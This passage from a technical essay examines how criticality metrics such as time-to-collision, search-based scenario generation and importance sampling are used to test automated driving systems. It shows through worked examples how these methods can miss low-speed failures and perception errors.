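Westhofen and colleagues consider it imperative to compute several metrics when searching motorway data, so that a critical clip is lost only if all of them miss it. This works when the metrics miss different situations, as TTC and post-encroachment time do. It doesn't help with a clip in which nothing dangerous happened. "Critical" in the table means that somebody was at risk in the recorded drive, so even a filter with a sensitivity of 100 per cent would drop a clip of a car stopping calmly in front of a pole. Dropping it would be correct under that definition, even if the next software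 version would hit the pole.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

One TTC threshold has legal force. It is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have no pedestrians and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid hitting it provided that

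TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the closing speed, and the TTC is taken when the outer edge of the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the intruding vehicle keeps its forward speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before that moment.

The formula follows from the ones for TTC and braking. A car that closes at speed v for a delay τ and then brakes at a rate b uses up a distance of vτ + v²/(2b) before the closing speed reaches zero. Dividing by v turns this distance into a time:

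TTC = τ + v / (2b)

This is the regulation's limit when b = 6 m/s² and τ = 0.35 s. The 0.35 s therefore acts like a delay before full braking, although the paragraph gives no reason for that figure. The rule is also equivalent to a time-to-brake threshold, because it applies whenever a car that can brake at 6 m/s² has more than 0.35 s left before it must start braking.

The limit is 1.18 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s, or a gap of 11.8 m, and 2.02 s at 20 m/s, or a gap of 40 m. Elsewhere the regulation uses required deceleration. It defines an "imminent collision risk", which permits an emergency manoeuvre, as one where braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision.

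This text comes from the 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023. Four supplements have followed, but they deal with other subjects, such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and where a car may change lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of changes to the regulation. A proposed fifth supplement would exempt lane keeping systems from the regulation if they already had approval under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That proposal was due for a vote in June 2026.

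The cut-in rule requires the car to avoid a collision when the TTC is above the limit. A tester who filtered recorded cut-ins with this formula and kept those with a TTC below the limit, as a criticality filter would, would be left with the cases that the rule doesn't cover. The regulation also has a general duty to avoid any collision that the system can safely avoid, but the clearly specified obligation concerns the easier cases.

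Testing at the limit would be enough if a car that passes a hard case always passed the easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls this property rationality and says that most test methods assume it. They also assume that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one position would complete it from every position along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots tested in the paper lacked these properties. A pass at the limit therefore doesn't show how the same software will behave with more time and space, which undermines the reason for keeping only the scenarios with the worst scores.

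### Searching for a worse score

Search-based testing starts from a logical scenario, which gives a range for each parameter instead of a fixed value. An optimiser then looks for the combination of values with the worst criticality score, so the method doesn't depend on what a fleet has recorded.

*Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) uses a simple motorway example in which the test car changes lanes behind another car. Five parameters vary: the speeds of both cars (80 to 130 km/h), the other car's starting position and starting time, and the moment at which the test car is told to change lanes. The score, or fitness function, is the smallest value during the lane change of the distance between the cars minus the safe following distance. A negative score means that the test car came too close. If the test car doesn't change lanes,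 the score is infinite, which steers the optimiser towards other scenarios.

The optimiser was a genetic algorithm, which simulates a batch of scenarios, favours those with the worst scores and combines their parameters to make the next batch. For instance, it might take the speed from one scenario and the starting position from another. Each search ran 20 rounds of 20 scenarios, or 400 simulated drives. Combining two bad scenarios often produces a worse one, but this is not guaranteed.

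When there are too many parameters for this, testers can train a model to create dangerous scenarios. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues trained an agent to do this in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024). The agent changes the weather, adds pedestrians and vehicles, and earns a higher reward as a collision becomes more likely. It produced 30 to 115 per cent more collision scenarios than an earlier method of the same type, and did up to 275 per cent better than random search. The agent also receives information about the tested system's perception errors, such as the largest difference between an object's actual position and the software's estimate of it.

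Most searches use only positions and speeds, which limits what they can find. Suppose a perception model recognises poles of every colour except one shade of yellow. As long as the car sees the pole and brakes in time, the score is the same for grey, red and green, so the optimiser can't use it to move towards the failing shade and would find it only by chance. Moving a vehicle closer, by contrast, makes the score worse at every step, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow.

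### The score belongs to the drive

A filter scores the car that made the recording, which may have had a different driver or different software. A search in simulation avoids this problem by scoring the system under test.

A car rolling towards the pole at 8 mph starts to brake gently 10 m away and stops 1 m short. Its required deceleration never exceeds 0.64 m/s² and its TTC never falls below 1.7 s. A filter that keeps only clips with a required deceleration above 3.5 m/s² or a TTC below 1.5 s therefore drops this one.

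Suppose a later software version fails to register the same pole and keeps rolling. The required deceleration again passes 3.5 m/s² only 1.8 m from the pole, half a second before contact. The metric flags the clip, but the developer sees the flag only after the collision, which would have led them to the clip anyway. Simulating the new version on the old clip could have revealed the fault beforehand, provided that the simulator reproduced whatever made the pole hard to recognise, but nobody ran that simulation because the old clip wasn't in the catalogue.

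Hauer and colleagues argue that a recorded scenario that is critical for the vehicle that recorded it may be easy for another. They tested this on three versions of one lane-change system. Version A kept a time gap of 0.5 s to other cars, and version B kept 1.2 s. Version C was version B with a gentler speed controller, which a developer might choose for comfort. They searched for the worst scenario for each version, then ran every version on all three scenarios. The table gives the smallest remaining margin in metres, with negative numbers for violations of the safe distance.

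| Scenario | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Worst found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Worst found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Version A came 14 m too close in its own worst scenario but passed the other two, so a developer who had only those two would have approved it. In more complicated traffic, an old test can also become meaningless, because the new version may classify the gap as too small and pass a lane-change test by staying in its lane.

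The table also contains some evidence for reusing scenarios across versions, since Version C failed in all three and any of them would have exposed its fault. The experiment shows that a good test for one version can be useless for another, but not how often this happens with trained models. Its planner had a conventional design with no learned parts, and the set-up left out sensing altogether. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations that no engineer meant to affect.

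Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to purely random testing. That seems too strong when another driver creates the danger. A lorry that swerves without warning endangers any car beside it, so part of the score carries over from the recorded car to the new one. The claim fits better when the recorded car's own behaviour determined how close the encounter became, as when it passes a pole.

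Other researchers define criticality so that it depends on the vehicle. In *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) count a scenario as critical if the tested vehicle's own TTC or braking crosses a threshold in it. The set of critical scenarios then changes whenever the vehicle's abilities change, and they conclude that testers have to keep sampling new ones. Hauer and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the logical scenarios and repeating the search for each version, which in their example takes another 400 simulations each time for a single type of lane change.

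The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took 229 scenarios that were unsafe in one commercial simulator and reproduced them in another. Only 78 were still unsafe, and 106 were no longer even critical, because distances between the road users had changed.

### How searches drift towards unavoidable crashes

A search for the lowest TTC can succeed by choosing crashes that braking cannot prevent. If a test car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle that cuts in 15 m ahead, TTC is 1.5 s and the test car needs to brake at 3.3 m/s². At 8 m, TTC is 0.8 s and the test car needs 6.3 m/s². At 5 m, TTC is 0.5 s and the test car needs 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for a dry road. TTC keeps falling as the gap shrinks, even when braking can no longer prevent the crash, so the optimiser moves towards the 5 m cut-in, where the test is least informative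 about the software.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects several counts showing that other vehicles often cause the accidents found by published searches. In a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by AV-Fuzzer, other vehicles caused 151. Another method placed vehicles at random and had them drive at constant speed whatever the test car did, and these vehicles caused all 1,109 of its accidents. Some tools do much better. For example, other vehicles caused only 10 of the 31 accidents generated by DriveFuzz.

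Simulations that produce more crashes don't necessarily reveal more faults in the test car. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) compares ways of arranging the vehicles at the start of a simulation. One method used a hand-written rule to place hostile vehicles close to the test car. It produced collisions in 9.07 per cent of runs, but the test car was at fault in only 0.87 per cent of runs. A learned method produced collisions in 4.20 per cent of runs, with the test car at fault in 0.97 per cent. The hand-written rule also kept producing the same kind of failure and missed dangers that develop from further away.

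Testers can screen out impossible cases with a reference driver, a simple driver model that stands in for the real system. If the reference driver could have avoided the crash, the tested system is to blame. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) checks its generated collisions against three such models. The main one follows the standard of a competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 157 and brakes gradually. The result depends on the model's skill, because a clumsy reference driver makes a difficult but manageable scenario look impossible. Screening also only removes scenarios that are too hard, such as the 5 m cut-in, so it does not add the pole to the catalogue.

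### Do learned systems fail more often in high-scoring scenarios?

These weaknesses would matter little if learned systems failed almost only in high-scoring scenarios. A direct test would score a large set of recordings, run one learned system on the high-scoring ones and on a random sample, and count the failures in each. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Several recent studies are similar, but they mostly compare ordinary scenes with scenes that someone has made more dangerous.

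The closest study is *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). It tests two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on ordinary traffic scenes and on altered versions in which one vehicle attacks the test car. Each planner drove each scenario four times, and a run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or left the drivable area. Both planners failed more often in the altered versions, by 5 to 15 percentage points, mainly when the attacker crossed the car's path or braked in front of it. A deterministic reactive planner, included for reference, failed in 8 per cent of the altered scenarios and 1 per cent of the originals. Its 7-point increase is in the same range, so the result reflects how hard the scenarios are for planners in general and doesn't isolate a weakness of learned ones.

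*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* kept the driving policies fixed and changed only the starting scene. Tuning its generator to produce dangerous scenes raised the rate of TTC < 3 s from 3.62 to 5.64 per cent and the rate of at-fault collisions from 0.38 to 0.97 per cent. Part of this joint increase is automatic, because a car that runs into the vehicle ahead must first pass through a low TTC.

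The same difficulty affects a test of seven end-to-end models, which use a single network to turn sensor data into a driving path. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added dangerously moving pedestrians to reconstructed camera scenes, and the models' average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. That score includes TTC and also route completion, which drops sharply when a collision ends the run. One model, DiffDrive, fell from 94.6 to 51.9 overall, but only from 99.0 to 86.2 on the component for avoiding collisions.

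*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined whether two learned driving models had detected the threatening vehicles they hit in simulated collision tests. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collision runs, and SparseDrive in 95.8 per cent. A vehicle counted as detected if the model picked it up in at least half of the frames at distances of 5 to 35 m, and changing that cut-off made little difference. The models mostly coped with stationary threats but crashed in more than half of frontal encounters.

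The high-scoring scenarios in this study exposed a great many planning failures and hardly any perception failures, which has two possible explanations. Perception may be the more reliable part of such models, in which case harmless-looking scenes would contain fewer failures than critics suspect. Or the tests may rarely challenge perception, because they use vehicles in plain view and make them dangerous through their movement. A crash test with a clearly visible car can't show which explanation is right.

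A score can also rank systems differently than collision rate does. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compared four learned planners by a learned risk score and by collision rate. The two measures agreed on first and second place but ranked the other two planners, UniAD and VAD, in opposite orders. The comparison used at most 15 clips per planner, so it is little more than an illustration.

A proper comparison would have to calculate the score before the tested system reacts, because otherwise a crash raises the score that is supposed to predict it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) has a suitable measure for pedestrians. It uses only the car's current speed and its distance from the pedestrian to calculate the braking needed to stop 2 m short. The paper then compares the paths the system plans with and without the pedestrian in view, which shows whether the system responds to the pedestrian.

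The comparison would also have to include the recordings that a filter drops. Suppose that a learned system fails in 10 per cent of 500 high-scoring recordings and in 1 per cent of the other 9,500. The failure rate is ten times higher in the recordings that the filter keeps, which would look like a success in any of the studies above. But the catalogue contains only 50 of the 145 failures, and the other 95 are in recordings that nobody tested.

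## Weighting test results by criticality

A recording that a filter drops cannot enter the test catalogue. Importance sampling, which over-represents dangerous-looking scenarios and corrects for this with weights, can give such a recording a small chance of being included.

### How importance sampling works

Testers want to know how likely an ADS is to fail in a scenario drawn at random from real traffic:

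failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Here x is a scenario, such as a car cutting in 20 m ahead at a closing speed of 5 m/s. P(x) is its natural probability, meaning how often it comes up on the road, and f(x) is the chance that the ADS fails in it. The sum runs over all scenarios.

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios from the natural distribution, as a test drive on public roads does, and divide the number of failures by the number of tests. If the true rate is two per million, it takes half a million tests on average to see the first failure, and about 21 million to estimate the rate to within 30 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

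With importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a test distribution q(x) of their own choosing. Each failure then counts with a weight:

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

estimate = (sum of the weights of all failed tests) / (number of tests)

If the tester runs a scenario 1,000 times as often as it occurs naturally, a failure in it has a weight of 0.001. If they run it a tenth as often, the weight is 10.

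These weights cancel the distortion exactly. On average, scenario x makes up a share q(x) of the tests and fails in a fraction f(x) of them. With its weight of P(x)/q(x), it adds q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x) × f(x) to the estimate, which is its true contribution to the failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test campaign equals the true failure rate.

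The cancellation fails where q(x) is zero, because a scenario that is never drawn cannot be weighted. The estimate is then too low by P(x) × f(x) for each missing scenario. To keep it unbiased, the tester must give every scenario in which the system can fail a nonzero chance of being drawn.

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single campaign. The number of tests needed for a given precision is

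n = (1.96 / (β × failure rate))² × σ²

where β is the permitted relative error at 95 per cent confidence and σ² is the variance of one weighted test result. A good test distribution makes σ² small by concentrating the tests where P(x) × f(x) is large. But the tester doesn't know f(x), because measuring it is the purpose of the tests.

### Exposure frequency times manoeuvre challenge

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, replace the unknown f(x) with the failure chance of a reference driver. They define the criticality of a scenario as

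V(x) = exposure frequency × manoeuvre challenge

Exposure frequency is the natural probability P(x), and manoeuvre challenge is the chance that the reference driver fails in x. Unlike the usual meaning of "criticality", this one also depends on how common a scenario is. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting a car, which is extremely dangerous but so rare that it is no use for measuring how well the car drives. Including exposure helps prevent the search from drifting towards freak crashes, as searches for the lowest TTC do.

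*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the companion paper, works through the example of a motorway cut-in. The exposure frequencies come from 414,770 cut-ins that instrumented cars recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The scenarios vary only in the gap and the speed difference at the moment of the cut-in, and a grid over these two variables gives 3,420 scenarios. The reference driver is the intelligent driver model, a formula for a car's acceleration based on its speed, the gap ahead and the speed difference.

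Scenarios with a criticality above a threshold form a library. The search for them favours a low enhanced time-to-collision in simulations of the reference driver and penalises scenarios far from everyday traffic. In the cut-in case, the library contains 184 scenarios, about 5 per cent of the grid.

Testers then draw 95 per cent of the tests from the library, in proportion to criticality, and spread the other 5 per cent evenly over the remaining scenarios. That 5 per cent keeps the estimate unbiased even if the tested vehicle fails in scenarios outside the library.

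The share also depends on the reference driver. Part I recommends setting it to the fraction of the reference driver's failures that fall outside the library. That fraction measures how complete the library is for the reference driver, but the tested system may fail outside the library much more often.

### Reported speed-ups

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same research group, extends the method from single manoeuvres to continuous driving. The surrounding vehicles behave like recorded human drivers most of the time. At each step, the program calculates the criticality of every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make. If any value is above the threshold, the program makes the most critical vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. It changed fewer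 than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near the test car.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when and how a surrounding vehicle should attack, rewarding it for choices that reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate. Crashes are so rare that the network learned nothing from ordinary training, so the method removes safe moments from the training data. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of all time steps. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, describes the discarded material as long spans in which other drivers and pedestrians behave responsibly and as expected.

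The table lists the main results. In each row, both methods had to reach the same relative error, either 20 or 30 per cent.

| Year and case | System tested | Tests with natural sampling | Tests with weighted sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, cut-in | Simulated cruise control with emergency braking | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 |
| 2019, motorway exit | Simulated lane-change planner | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 |
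| 2019, car following | Same as for the cut-in | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 |
| 2021, motorway | Simulated rule-based driver | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| 2021, motorway | Simulated driver trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| 2023, motorway | Simulated vehicle | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
| 2023, motorway test track | Real car running Autoware | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
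| 2023, urban test track | Real car running Autoware | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The motorway-exit case measured how often the vehicle missed its exit, and the other cases measured crashes. The researchers ran Autoware, an open-source ADS, on a Lincoln MKZ.

At one test a minute, 25 million track tests would take 47 years, so the natural-sampling figures for the track must have been calculated rather than measured. The other vehicles on the track were virtual, so the tests show how the car reacts to traffic but provide little evidence of how well its sensors detect a real vehicle.

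In 2023, the researchers checked the weighted results by simulating about 234 million natural drives as well as 3.15 million adversarial ones. The weighted crash rates matched the natural ones for each type of crash, within the precision of the tests. But the published crash rates imply about 10,000 crashes in the adversarial drives and only about 37 in the natural ones. With so few natural crashes, a kind of failure responsible for one in 40 of them could easily have gone unnoticed.

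The 2021 driver trained by reinforcement learning is the best evidence that the method can work for learned systems. The reference drivers were conventional formulas for following and changing lanes, yet the weighted estimates matched the natural ones for all five types of accident. All of those accidents were collisions with other moving vehicles, a kind of danger the reference drivers must also handle.

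### Two classes of failure

An invented example shows what happens when an ADS also fails in scenarios that look harmless. The ADS fails only in two classes of scenario. Class A scenarios look dangerous, like a hard cut-in. Class B scenarios look harmless, like a slow approach to a pole or a parked car. Each class contributes one failure per million, so the true rate is two per million. The tester runs 10,000 tests, 99 per cent of them in class A.

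| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Failure chance | 0.01 | 0.000002 |
| Contribution to the true rate | 1 per million | 1 per million |
| Number of tests | 9,900 | 100 |
| Expected failures in the tests | 99 | 0.0002 |
| Weight of one failure | 0.000101 | 50 |
| Rise in the estimate per failure | 0.00000001 | 0.005 |

The tester will see about 99 failures in class A and almost certainly none in class B. The estimated failure rate is then one per million, half the true rate. The estimate also looks precise, because 99 failures give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per million. That would satisfy the 20 per cent precision rule, so the tester would stop testing.

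A class B failure turns up in about one in 5,000 such campaigns. It raises the estimate by 0.005, to about 2,500 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all campaigns is still exactly two per million, but no single campaign's estimate is likely to be close to that value.

The error estimate is wrong for the same reason. The true standard error is about 0.00007, roughly 700 times what the tester calculates from the class A failures. The tester can't see this in the data because the variance comes almost entirely from an event that hasn't yet occurred in the tests.

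Reporting the classes separately would be more honest. A hundred class B tests without a failure rule out only failure chances above about 3 per cent. Since class B makes up half of traffic, the whole campaign can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 per million.

### When the reference driver and the tested system fail in different places

Feng and colleagues prove that weighted sampling would give estimates with no variance if the tested vehicle's chance of failure were proportional to the reference driver's in every scenario. They add that this never fully holds in practice, and Part II attributes the range in its speed-ups, from 255 to 375,000 times, mainly to this mismatch.

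An approximate formula for the variance shows where a mismatch does most damage:

σ² ≈ Σ P(x)² × (f(x) − r(x))² / q(x)

Here r(x) is the reference driver's chance of failure. A scenario adds most to the variance if it is common on the road, rare in the tests, and handled differently by the two drivers. Class B meets all three conditions. A difference between the drivers in a rare, heavily tested cut-in adds very little by comparison.

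Feng and colleagues justify using a human-like reference driver by arguing that well-developed vehicles share basic behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance, and that many driving algorithms imitate people. This is reasonable for decisions in traffic. But the intelligent driver model receives the exact gap and speed difference as inputs, so although it can brake too weakly or too late, it cannot fail to detect a pole or misclassify smoke as a wall. Its chance of failure in a slow approach is zero, so multiplying it by an exposure of one half gives a criticality of zero.

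The cut-in study shows how large the weights can become. With 51 tests and a 5 per cent share for scenarios outside the library, only two or three tests fall outside it. That share is spread over 3,236 scenarios, so each has a test probability of about 0.000015. If a common cut-in among them has a natural probability of 0.001, a failure in it has a weight of about 65. Divided by 51 tests, that one failure would raise the estimated crash rate by about 1.3, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. The simulated vehicle evidently had no such failures, since its estimate agreed with the one from 96,300 natural tests. A tester with only 51 results from a new system could not rule them out.

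The later environments avoid part of this problem. The 2023 method leaves ordinary driving out of the surrounding vehicles' training, but the tests still include ordinary stretches, where the traffic behaves naturally. A crash in a run without any critical moment keeps a weight of 1. With 91,000 tests, one such crash would raise the estimated crash rate by about 0.000011, which is 70 times the natural crash rate in that study but not absurd. Such a crash is unlikely to appear, however, because the 91,000 tests, at 400 m each, cover about 36,000 km, while the natural tests they replace cover 76 million km.

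A badly trained version of the environment in the same paper also underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate. Its training data was collected with the same attack policy that the training was meant to improve. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like success. The researchers noticed the error because they could compare the estimate with the result from natural tests, but a developer who uses the method to avoid millions of natural tests won't have that result.

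"Natural" also has a narrow meaning in this work. The 2021 study built its traffic from recordings of motorway driving in daylight, on dry roads, at 20 to 40 m/s. The 2023 paper describes six layers of a driving environment but mainly varies two, moving objects and road geometry, and leaves others such as weather for future work. The paper defines an unbiased estimate as one with the same expected value as testing in the simulated natural environment. If that environment contains no smoke, failures in smoke have no weight, no matter how testers divide their tests.

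### Reserving tests for natural driving

The simplest fix is to draw a fixed share ε of the tests from the natural distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/ε. If half the tests are natural, for example, no failure can have a weight above 2. The campaign needs at most about 1/ε times as many tests as purely natural sampling, however badly the reference driver matches the system.

Feng and colleagues use a version of this at critical moments, where the attacking vehicle behaves naturally with probability ε. They tried three values of ε and averaged ten repeats. For the rule-based driver, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the number of tests needed from 185,000 to 114,000. The learned driver needed 9,400 tests at 0.1, 2,270 at 0.3 and 6,010 at 0.5. A larger ε can therefore reduce the number of tests when the reference driver is imperfect, and they recommend 0.5 as a robust choice.

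In the two-class example, the repair requires much more testing. The table compares ways of dividing the tests. In the mixed rows, every test that isn't natural goes to class A.

| Division of tests | Chance of a class B failure in 10,000 tests | Rise in the estimate per class B failure | Tests needed for 30% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% class A, 1% class B | 0.02% | 0.005 | 530 million |
| 10% natural | 0.1% | 0.001 | 107 million |
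| 50% natural | 0.5% | 0.0002 | 21 million |
| All natural | 1% | 0.0001 | 21 million |
| Best possible: 1.4% class A, 98.6% class B | 2% | 0.00005 | 5.5 million |

Reserving half the tests for natural driving removes the worst errors but also the whole speed-up. If the tester continues until the estimate is actually precise to 30 per cent, rather than stopping when the data look that precise, concentrating on class A is 25 times worse than not weighting at all. The best division is only four times faster than natural sampling, and it puts nearly all the tests in the class that looks harmless.

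### Using several reference drivers

Testers can also build the test distribution from several reference drivers, such as one that brakes late, one that follows too closely and one that changes lanes carelessly. If they draw a third of the tests from each driver's list of critical scenarios, every scenario is at least a third as likely to be tested as it would be if all the tests came from the best-matching driver's list. Compared with using that list alone, the weights are at most three times as large, and the campaign needs at most about three times as many tests. The extra tests are worth running when testers don't know in advance which driver matches best.

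But this works only if at least one of the reference drivers fails where the ADS fails. Three formulas that receive exact positions will all stop for the pole. A reference driver that sometimes misses objects would help if it missed the same objects as the ADS. A model that overlooks one object in a thousand at random would move some tests into class B, but those tests would be spread across all the poles and parked cars.

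### Updating the weights from test results

In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) adjust the scenario library during testing. They call critical scenarios that the library leaves out "underweight" and uncritical ones that it includes "overweight". For the cut-in scenario, they chose a reference driver unlike the tested vehicle to make both kinds of error large.

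The procedure begins with 50 tests, about half of them chosen at random from outside the library. A statistical model, Gaussian process regression, then uses the results to estimate the difference between the two drivers in similar, untested scenarios. Another 50 tests follow one at a time, each usually in the scenario where a result should reduce the variance most. After every test, the program corrects the reference driver's failure chances and rebuilds the library. A final 21 tests with the finished library give the crash rate.

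That makes 121 tests, compared with 2,090 using the original library and 190,000 using natural sampling. Over 100 repeats, the average was also 121, with a standard deviation of 18. The adjustment used 100 tests but reduced the total by almost 2,000.

This case suits the method well because it has only two variables and the scenarios in which a braking formula fails form a connected region, so one failure tells testers a lot about nearby scenarios. The method also treats a scenario as safe if the reference driver never fails in it and the results so far suggest no difference, and then tests it only occasionally, at random. Feng and colleagues note that, without information about where the underweight scenarios are, no search does better than random sampling.

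The procedure cannot learn from class B until a test there fails, which takes 500,000 class B tests on average. Every class B result before then confirms that the reference driver was right. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts test environments that use dense reinforcement learning, but any method that learns from observed failures has to observe one first.

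Ge and colleagues object to combining frequency and criticality because the errors in both estimates are hard to remove. Their own sampling ignores the natural distribution and tries to cover the whole range of scenarios. Each test represents a small region around it, and the program moves new tests away from old ones so that the regions overlap as little as possible. The tests therefore also include common scenarios that look harmless. However, the method doesn't estimate a failure rate, since the final score only falls with each critical scenario found. The tests also cover only the variables used to describe a scenario, which in their case all concern the behaviour of surrounding vehicles.

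The choice of variables can matter far more than the choice of weights. Suppose that every class B failure involves poles in one shade of yellow, that these poles appear in 0.02 per cent of all scenarios, and that the ADS fails in 0.5 per cent of those scenarios. The class B failure rate is then still one per million. A tester who knew about the yellow poles could split the tests evenly between them and class A, and reach 30 per cent precision with about 6,400 tests instead of 21 million. Importance sampling would then work as well as its advocates claim, but only because the scenario description included pole colour.

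## Perception and prediction errors that distort the score

A criticality metric takes its positions and speeds from an object list. For a recorded drive, the vehicle's own perception software usually produced that list, so knowing that yellow poles cause trouble helps a tester only if the software detected the poles. If the software missed an object, reported one that wasn't there or predicted the wrong path for one, the formula still returns an exact value, but for a scene that differs from the real one.

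### A missed pole, a false car and a braking bus

Suppose a car is rolling at 8 mph toward a pole that its perception model misses. The object list then contains nothing in the car's path, so TTC stays infinite or undefined and required deceleration stays zero, even when the bumper touches the pole.

A false object makes a scene seem more critical than it is. If a cloud of steam registers as a parked car 10 m ahead of a vehicle driving at 8 m/s, TTC is 1.3 s and the vehicle appears to need 3.2 m/s² of braking, although the road is empty.

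A wrong predicted path is harder to notice, because the object is in the list and has a plausible score. Suppose an ADS follows a bus at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m. The bus begins to brake at 2 m/s², but the software predicts that it will keep its speed, so a score based on that prediction shows no danger. Two seconds later the gap has shrunk to 8 m and the ADS needs to brake at about 2.9 m/s². After another second it needs 8 m/s², the maximum assumed earlier for a dry road.

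| Error | Score from the vehicle's own list or prediction | Score from the true positions and speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pole, 5 m ahead at 8 mph | TTC infinite, no braking needed | TTC 1.4 s, 1.3 m/s² |
| False car, 10 m ahead at 8 m/s | TTC 1.3 s, 3.2 m/s² | TTC infinite, no braking needed |
| Braking bus, after two seconds | TTC infinite, no braking needed | TTC 2.0 s, 2.9 m/s² |

A perfect object list would give the pole a finite TTC instead of an infinite one, but the required deceleration would still be low, so a filter could still miss a slow approach.

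Losing sight of an object even briefly can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a lead vehicle on a motorway that disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s, which led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began braking 0.6 s late on average. The lowest TTC was 0.7 s, compared with 1.9 s under normal perception, so a filter that selects runs with a TTC below 1.5 s would keep the faulty runs and drop the normal ones. Tracking can also lose a person after the vehicle has hit them, as happened in the Cruise dragging crash.

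### The vehicle's own list and independent labels

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes offline evaluation, where the true state of the scene is known, from online evaluation, where a vehicle can only estimate its safety while driving. The true state, or ground truth, may come from people who draw boxes around objects in recorded sensor data, or from a simulator's internal records. Drones and roadside scanners can also provide positions that don't depend on the vehicle's software.

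A score computed from the vehicle's own object list measures the danger in the scene as the software represented it, which may differ from the actual danger measured using independent labels. A large difference between the two scores points to an error in perception or prediction, even when neither score is alarming. But labelling is expensive, so a developer filtering a fleet's recordings will often have only the vehicle's own list, and the drives with the most serious omissions from that list can then receive the safest scores.

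Independent data also contain errors. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, research on safety measures has largely assumed that trajectories are accurate. A roadside tracker can do well on standard benchmarks and still lose a road user, or confuse two of them, just as they are deciding who goes first. These errors tend to be concentrated in the places where conflicts happen.

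Selecting scenarios by their worst scores also picks up measurement errors. *Highway traffic data* (2019) reports a manual check of 36 tracks from the highD motorway recordings whose lowest TTC was 0.8 s or less. Five of them, or 14 per cent, had object-recognition faults. One stationary vehicle also appeared to be moving slowly backwards, which gave it a negative time headway.

Accurate labels correct a metric's input but don't change its formula. Time-to-collision (TTC) missed the cut-in that Yan and colleagues replayed, even though it was computed from exact positions.

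### How much braking a perception error would demand

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* uses independent labels to grade perception errors by their consequences. In each frame, a program pairs the objects reported by the perception software with labelled objects whose centres are no more than 2 m away. Unpaired labelled objects count as missed, and unpaired reported objects count as false. The program then uses reachable sets to check whether a collision with the missed or false object is physically possible within 5 s.

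For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss, up to a cap of 10 m/s². For a false object, the program calculates the required deceleration in each frame, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, and multiplies the average by the time for which the false object lasted:

false speed reduction = duration × average required deceleration

The study applied these measures to two public, labelled driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. It tested two perception systems that use lidar, AB3DMOT and CenterPoint, and one that uses lidar and cameras, BEVFusion.

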